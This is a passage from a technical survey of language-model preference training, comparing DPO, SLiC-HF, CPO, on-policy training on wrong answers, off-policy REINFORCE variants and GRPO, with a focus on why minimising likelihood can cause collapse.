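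The same paper repeated the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-IT. DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, whereas the modified optimiser raised it to 81.4%. Training only on the half of the pairs selected by CHES score raised it to 84.6%, and combining the two remedies raised it to 93.2%. Ordinary DPO reduced refusals far less here than in the original experiment, where the rate fell to 54.8%, so the modified optimiser had a smaller drop to prevent.

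None of this gives the loss a finite minimum. The optimiser changes the path that training takes, but a long enough run could still increase the lead of preferred responses over rejected ones.

### The missing weight or the missing constraint

Distinguishing between the DPO paper's two explanations for the collapse requires methods that lack DPO's weight or its reference model but restrain likelihood minimisation in some other way.

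SLiC-HF, a method from 2023, comes close. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues give its loss as

max(0, δ − log p(preferred) + log p(dispreferred)) − λ log p(good response),

where the good response comes from the supervised data or from the supervised model's own best output. Until the preferred response is ahead by the margin δ, the gradient of the first term is exactly that of the baseline at α = 1, with equal weight on every such pair. Beyond the margin it is zero. The loss contains no reference model. CPO, another variant, treats the reference model as uniform, which removes it from the lead.

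The sharpness-aware experiments used both methods as baselines. They were run on the two datasets where the DPO paper's baseline failed, with that paper's default batch size and learning rate. The table gives both methods' win rates without the modified optimiser.

| Method | TL;DR, against supervised model | TL;DR, against preferred summaries | Dialogue, against supervised model | Dialogue, against preferred responses |
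|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.2% | 34.8% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| SLiC-HF | 91.9% | 31.4% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| CPO | 91.0% | 39.4% | 66.6% | 58.2% |

A collapsed model that only repeated "when" would not beat a competent summariser nine times out of ten, so these runs are good evidence that preference training doesn't need a reference model to avoid collapse. SLiC-HF's result also counts against the view that DPO's particular weight is essential, because an abrupt stop at a margin, together with a likelihood term, worked about as well. That favours the broader explanation that the baseline failed because it had no effective restraint.

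Comparing SLiC-HF with the baseline isn't a clean ablation, because they differ in both the stop and the extra likelihood term. One could also regard the stop as a crude weight that switches from 1 to 0. The decisive run would take working DPO code, replace σ(−βM) with a constant 0.5 and change nothing else. Removing the weight also removes the reference model's influence, so this run would test both together. A второй run could test the reference model alone by keeping the weight and deleting the two log p_ref terms from M. Each change takes about a line of code, and running them on TL;DR with the baseline's original GPT-J model would show whether the missing weight was enough to cause the collapse.

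## When the negative examples come from the model itself

Some models improve when they train only on their own wrong answers, even though they have no preferred responses to imitate. Whether minimising likelihood ends in collapse depends mainly on how often training penalises each response.

### Learning mathematics from wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program gave every answer a reward of +1 if correct and −1 if not. One version of the training used only the correct answers and raised their probability, while another used only the wrong answers and lowered theirs. Neither version had a KL penalty.

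Zhu and colleagues compared both with PPO and GRPO, which use all the answers. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model write a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH: 1 | MATH: 256 | AIME 2025: 1 | AIME 2025: 256 | AMC23: 1 | AMC23: 256 |
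|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, training on wrong answers alone came within two points of the best method on every test. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat the untrained model, while training on correct answers alone did worse than the untrained model. The lead on AIME is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is just two problems.

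Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode off. After training on wrong answers alone, the model solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% with the mode on. Training on correct answers alone made the model worse on MATH and AMC23.

The model's predictions also stayed varied. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions on test problems remained close to its level before this training, while training on correct answers alone lowered it quickly. In the DPO paper's collapsed summaries, by contrast, nearly all the probability had gone to one word.

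### Sampling makes the push fade

When a dataset is fixed, each pass through it penalises an unwanted response once, however improbable the response has become. If the model has to write the response first, training penalises it only as often as it turns up. A response with probability p turns up in a share p of the samples, so its average contribution to the update is

p × gradient of log p = gradient of p.

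The two sides are equal because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Therefore, although each update lowers log p, on-policy training minimises p, which cannot fall below zero.

The gradient of the 2019 loss is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so the two gradients are almost the same when p is small. The table compares the average downward push on the logit of an unwanted token.

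| Probability of the token | Likelihood minimisation on fixed data | 2019 loss | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| One in a million | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The push against unwanted text thus fades as that text becomes rare with both the 2019 loss and on-policy training, but not with the DPO paper's baseline. Unlike the 2019 loss, on-policy training also hardly changes the probability of a token that is nearly certain. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the near-certain tokens in a wrong answer are often ordinary grammar.

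The paper's gradient analysis uses a simplified loss and gives the push as p(1 − p), as in the last column. The loss used in training also divides each token's probability by its value when the model wrote the token. A rare token therefore gets a nearly full-strength push each time the model writes it, and the average push is small only because this happens rarely. The loss also stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen by 20% from that value, which limits the damage one batch can do.

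A model hardly ever writes exactly the same long answer twice, so for long answers, the total probability of all wrong answers matters more than the probability of any one of them. That total is the model's error rate, and on-policy training on wrong answers minimises it.

The error rate and the accuracy add up to 1, so lowering one is the same as raising the other. The two objectives Zhu and colleagues define, one for training on wrong answers and one for training on correct answers, therefore differ only by a constant and have the same average gradient. The differences in the results must come from practical details, such as the limited number of samples, the 20% rule or the reuse of each batch for several updates. The results don't show that negative examples are inherently better at preserving variety.

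The second consequence is that gibberish counts as a wrong answer. If probability drifted towards nonsense, the model would start to write it, and the checking program would give it −1. A fixed set of preference pairs never contains the nonsense that the model is drifting towards. In the earlier example with three responses, the DPO paper's baseline had the same loss whether the probability moved to the preferred response or to an unseen one. If the unseen response is nonsense, the error rate is 0.101 when the probability moves to the preferred response and 0.991 when it moves to the unseen one, so on-policy training strongly favours the preferred response.

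This feedback and the fading push are separate protections, and the 2019 loss lacks the feedback when the negative examples come from a dataset. Zhu and colleagues' experiments had both protections, so we can't tell from them which one prevented a collapse.

### What fresh samples do not prevent

Fresh samples don't remove the squeezing effect, in which probability moves towards the most likely remaining token. For a single penalised token, the average on-policy update has the same direction as likelihood minimisation but is smaller, so the probabilities follow the same path more slowly. For a rare token, they move at almost the same pace as under the 2019 loss.

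Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they also trained on correct answers at a tenth of the weight. That mixture reached 76.6% on MATH at the first attempt, matching PPO, and did better on AIME than training on wrong answers alone for most numbers of attempts allowed. A small amount of training on correct answers seems to be enough to keep longer runs stable.

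They also worked mostly with Qwen models, which already reason well. When training lowers the probability of a wrong step in such a model, the next most likely step has a good chance of being right. A weaker model might have no good alternative, and if training needs hundreds of thousands of samples to find one, the decline could begin first.

### Reusing old samples

The simplest algorithm for training a model on its own responses is REINFORCE. The model writes a response, and the algorithm moves the model's parameters along the gradient of the response's log-probability, multiplied by the reward. Sampling new responses for every update is slow, so developers often reuse old ones. This makes the training off-policy and removes the protection that fresh sampling provided.

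*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when REINFORCE runs on a fixed set of answers, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. In this setting, REINFORCE raises log p for the correct answers and lowers it for the wrong ones. This is the same as the DPO paper's baseline, apart from the pairing of responses.

They tested it with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 problems, and they trained it on those answers for one pass, without a KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most answers lacked the phrase "The answer is" and were counted as invalid. Le Roux and colleagues call these outputs degenerate, although a fluent solution that left out the phrase would also count as invalid.

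This collapse bears on two of the possible explanations for the DPO paper's result. About a third of the answers were wrong, which roughly corresponds to α = 0.5, so a moderately lower α may not be enough to make the loss safe. The model itself had also written all the negative examples before training began, so training can collapse without off-policy negatives from another model, though those might make it worse.

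Le Roux and colleagues' remedy multiplies the update for each wrong answer by

p / p(start), or by 1 if this ratio is above 1,

where p(start) is the answer's probability under the model that wrote it. The gradient of log p times this ratio is the gradient of p divided by a constant, so the push fades again as the answer becomes rare. It fades quickly. If a wrong answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, the weight is 0.00005, whereas the weight in Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) at β = 0.1 would still be 0.54.

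With this weight, accuracy rose well above the starting model's and the share of invalid answers fell. The two methods differ only in the weight they give wrong answers, so this is close to the controlled comparison that the DPO paper lacks. It is the best evidence so far that pushing down the probability of wrong answers can cause a collapse if the push doesn't fade, and that making it fade can prevent one. However, the result comes from mathematics problems, where the labels are reliable, rather than from summaries.

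Le Roux and colleagues also proved that their objective becomes unbounded if the weight has any minimum above zero, however small. Capping the weight at 1 matters too. In a harsher test, with 60% wrong answers and a much looser limit on the size of each update, a version without the cap produced 31% invalid answers, compared with 12% for the starting model. The capped version still improved on the starting model.

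Negative examples can make up most of the training weight if the push against each one fades as it becomes less likely. Le Roux and colleagues got the highest accuracy when correct answers made up only 10–20% of the total weight. Removing all the wrong answers kept training stable but gave clearly lower accuracy.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that off-policy training should emphasise successes. Its method subtracts a number V from every reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the model only imitates correct answers when V = 0 and learns only from wrong ones when V = 1. On-policy, V doesn't change the average update, but on old samples it determines where training ends up.

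They proved this for a model in which every answer has its own logit. Suppose an old model gave two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2, so its average reward was 0.8. If training starts from the old model, their formula gives the following final probabilities.

| V | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
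| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, training penalises only the wrong answer, yet the second correct answer also disappears. This is the extreme case of the squeezing effect. The data give no reason to prefer the first correct answer to the second, but the first started out more likely, and because the penalty's push never fades, the gap between them keeps widening.

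Arnal and colleagues show that when V is below the old model's average reward, the final model is at least as good as the old one and can usually still produce several answers. When V is at or above that average, the final model usually produces only one answer, which may not be a good one. They report that their experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B support choosing a low V.

For rewards of 1 and 0, V is below the average reward exactly when the correct answers have more total weight than the wrong ones. So Arnal and colleagues need positive examples to make up more than half the weight, while Le Roux and colleagues did best with 10–20%. The two findings are compatible because only Le Roux and colleagues made the push on wrong answers fade. Without that fading, positive examples have to outweigh negative ones.

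The condition applies to each problem separately, so the collapse on GSM8K may not be an exception, even though two-thirds of the answers there were correct. On problems that the starting model solved less than half the time, the wrong answers had more weight than the correct ones, and they may have caused the collapse.

Two later papers, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), explain the benefit of a low V more simply. Lowering V by some amount adds that amount to the weight of every old answer, right or wrong, which is the same as adding a term that trains the model to imitate the old one. Like a KL penalty, this term keeps the model close to the text it started from.

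A 2025 student project at Stanford added a penalty to DPO on the response that the starting model generated under greedy decoding, as in the method described in the previous section. With a penalty based on the 2019 loss, training on 8,000 preference pairs gave a win rate of 87.9% against the supervised model, while DPO alone reached 74.9% with 60,000 pairs. The project did not test unlikelihood training by itself. It used one model with half a billion parameters and evaluated responses only with a reward model. On the full data, a penalty that lowered log p directly did about as well as the one based on the 2019 loss, so the result doesn't favour either formula.

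### Correct steps in wrong answers

On-policy training can still make good answers less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had small models write eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, measured the change in the likelihood of the correct answers, and reset the model. That likelihood rose very little for many questions, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell for a considerable number.

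Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the updates against wrong answers, the likelihood of the correct answers rose several times as much as with full GRPO on many of the affected questions, but it rose less on some other questions.

The wrong answers to the affected questions were often nearly right. One question asks how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer lists all the primes correctly but then leaves out 29 at the last step and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of that answer equally, including the correct list and words such as "prime" and "odd", which correct answers also need. The same mechanism causes likelihood displacement in DPO, and Deng and colleagues measure it by extending the CHES score from pairs of responses to groups.

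GRPO can penalise a lone mistake heavily. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The weights in a group always sum to zero, which puts GRPO exactly on Arnal and colleagues' threshold. This is harmless with fresh samples but leaves little margin when many updates reuse the same batch.

Dropping the negative updates does not solve the problem. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The last row gives the score when Deng and colleagues weakened the penalty only on the tokens that most harmed the correct answers.

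| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.1 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 41.1 |
| GRPO with selective penalties | 41.9 |

These differences are small, since solving two more problems on AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, would raise the average by 1.3 points. But selective penalties also raised the average by 0.9 to 2.4 points in four other set-ups.

The effect may be more serious in longer tasks. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links it to the collapse of models trained with GRPO to use search tools. According to its analysis, the most harmful wrong responses are those that resemble correct ones and those the model gave a low probability. The second finding fits the calculation above, in which fresh samples seldom contain a rare token, but the token receives a nearly full push whenever they do.

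### Negative updates over a whole run

Most of these explanations, including the squeezing effect, describe a single update. Wang and colleagues warn that extending them to a whole run of DPO or PPO "can be misleading", because the model keeps changing and positive updates interact with negative ones. They therefore applied endpoint probing, the test they had used on NPO, to other methods. At saved points in training, it estimates whether the next update moves the model towards the answers it gives at the end of training. The estimate is the inner product of two gradients. Because gradients add, they could compute it separately for the positive and negative parts of the loss.

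NPO's updates, which are all negative, had pointed towards the final answers throughout. In methods that also have positive updates, the pattern was different.

| Method | Positive updates | Negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Towards the final answers | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Towards them early, away later | Away from them early, towards them later |
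| PPO | Towards them | Away from them |
| GRPO | Towards them | Mostly away from them |

The tests used Pythia and Qwen models for DPO and PPO. For GRPO, they used a Gemma model learning to call software functions. An update that points away from the final answers isn't necessarily harmful. The win rate fell when Wang and colleagues removed DPO's negative updates early in training, and also when they removed its positive updates later. They suggest that the positive and negative updates restrain each other.

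For PPO and GRPO, they suggest that negative updates keep the model exploring instead of settling on the answers it already favours. That would fit the high entropy in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but the probing scores can't confirm it, since an update may move the model away from the final answers without moving it towards better ones. It is also unclear why the two parts oppose each other, since both should on average push the same way when the samples are fresh and the reward is simply right or wrong. Graded rewards or reused batches may be the reason.

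Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of the negative updates during training. For DPO, they gradually shifted weight from the positive part to the negative part. For PPO and GRPO, they tried weakening the negative part at intervals, scaling it by a constant, or strengthening it as the model solved more problems. Averaged over three runs, the adjusted versions scored higher than the standard ones on every task tested.
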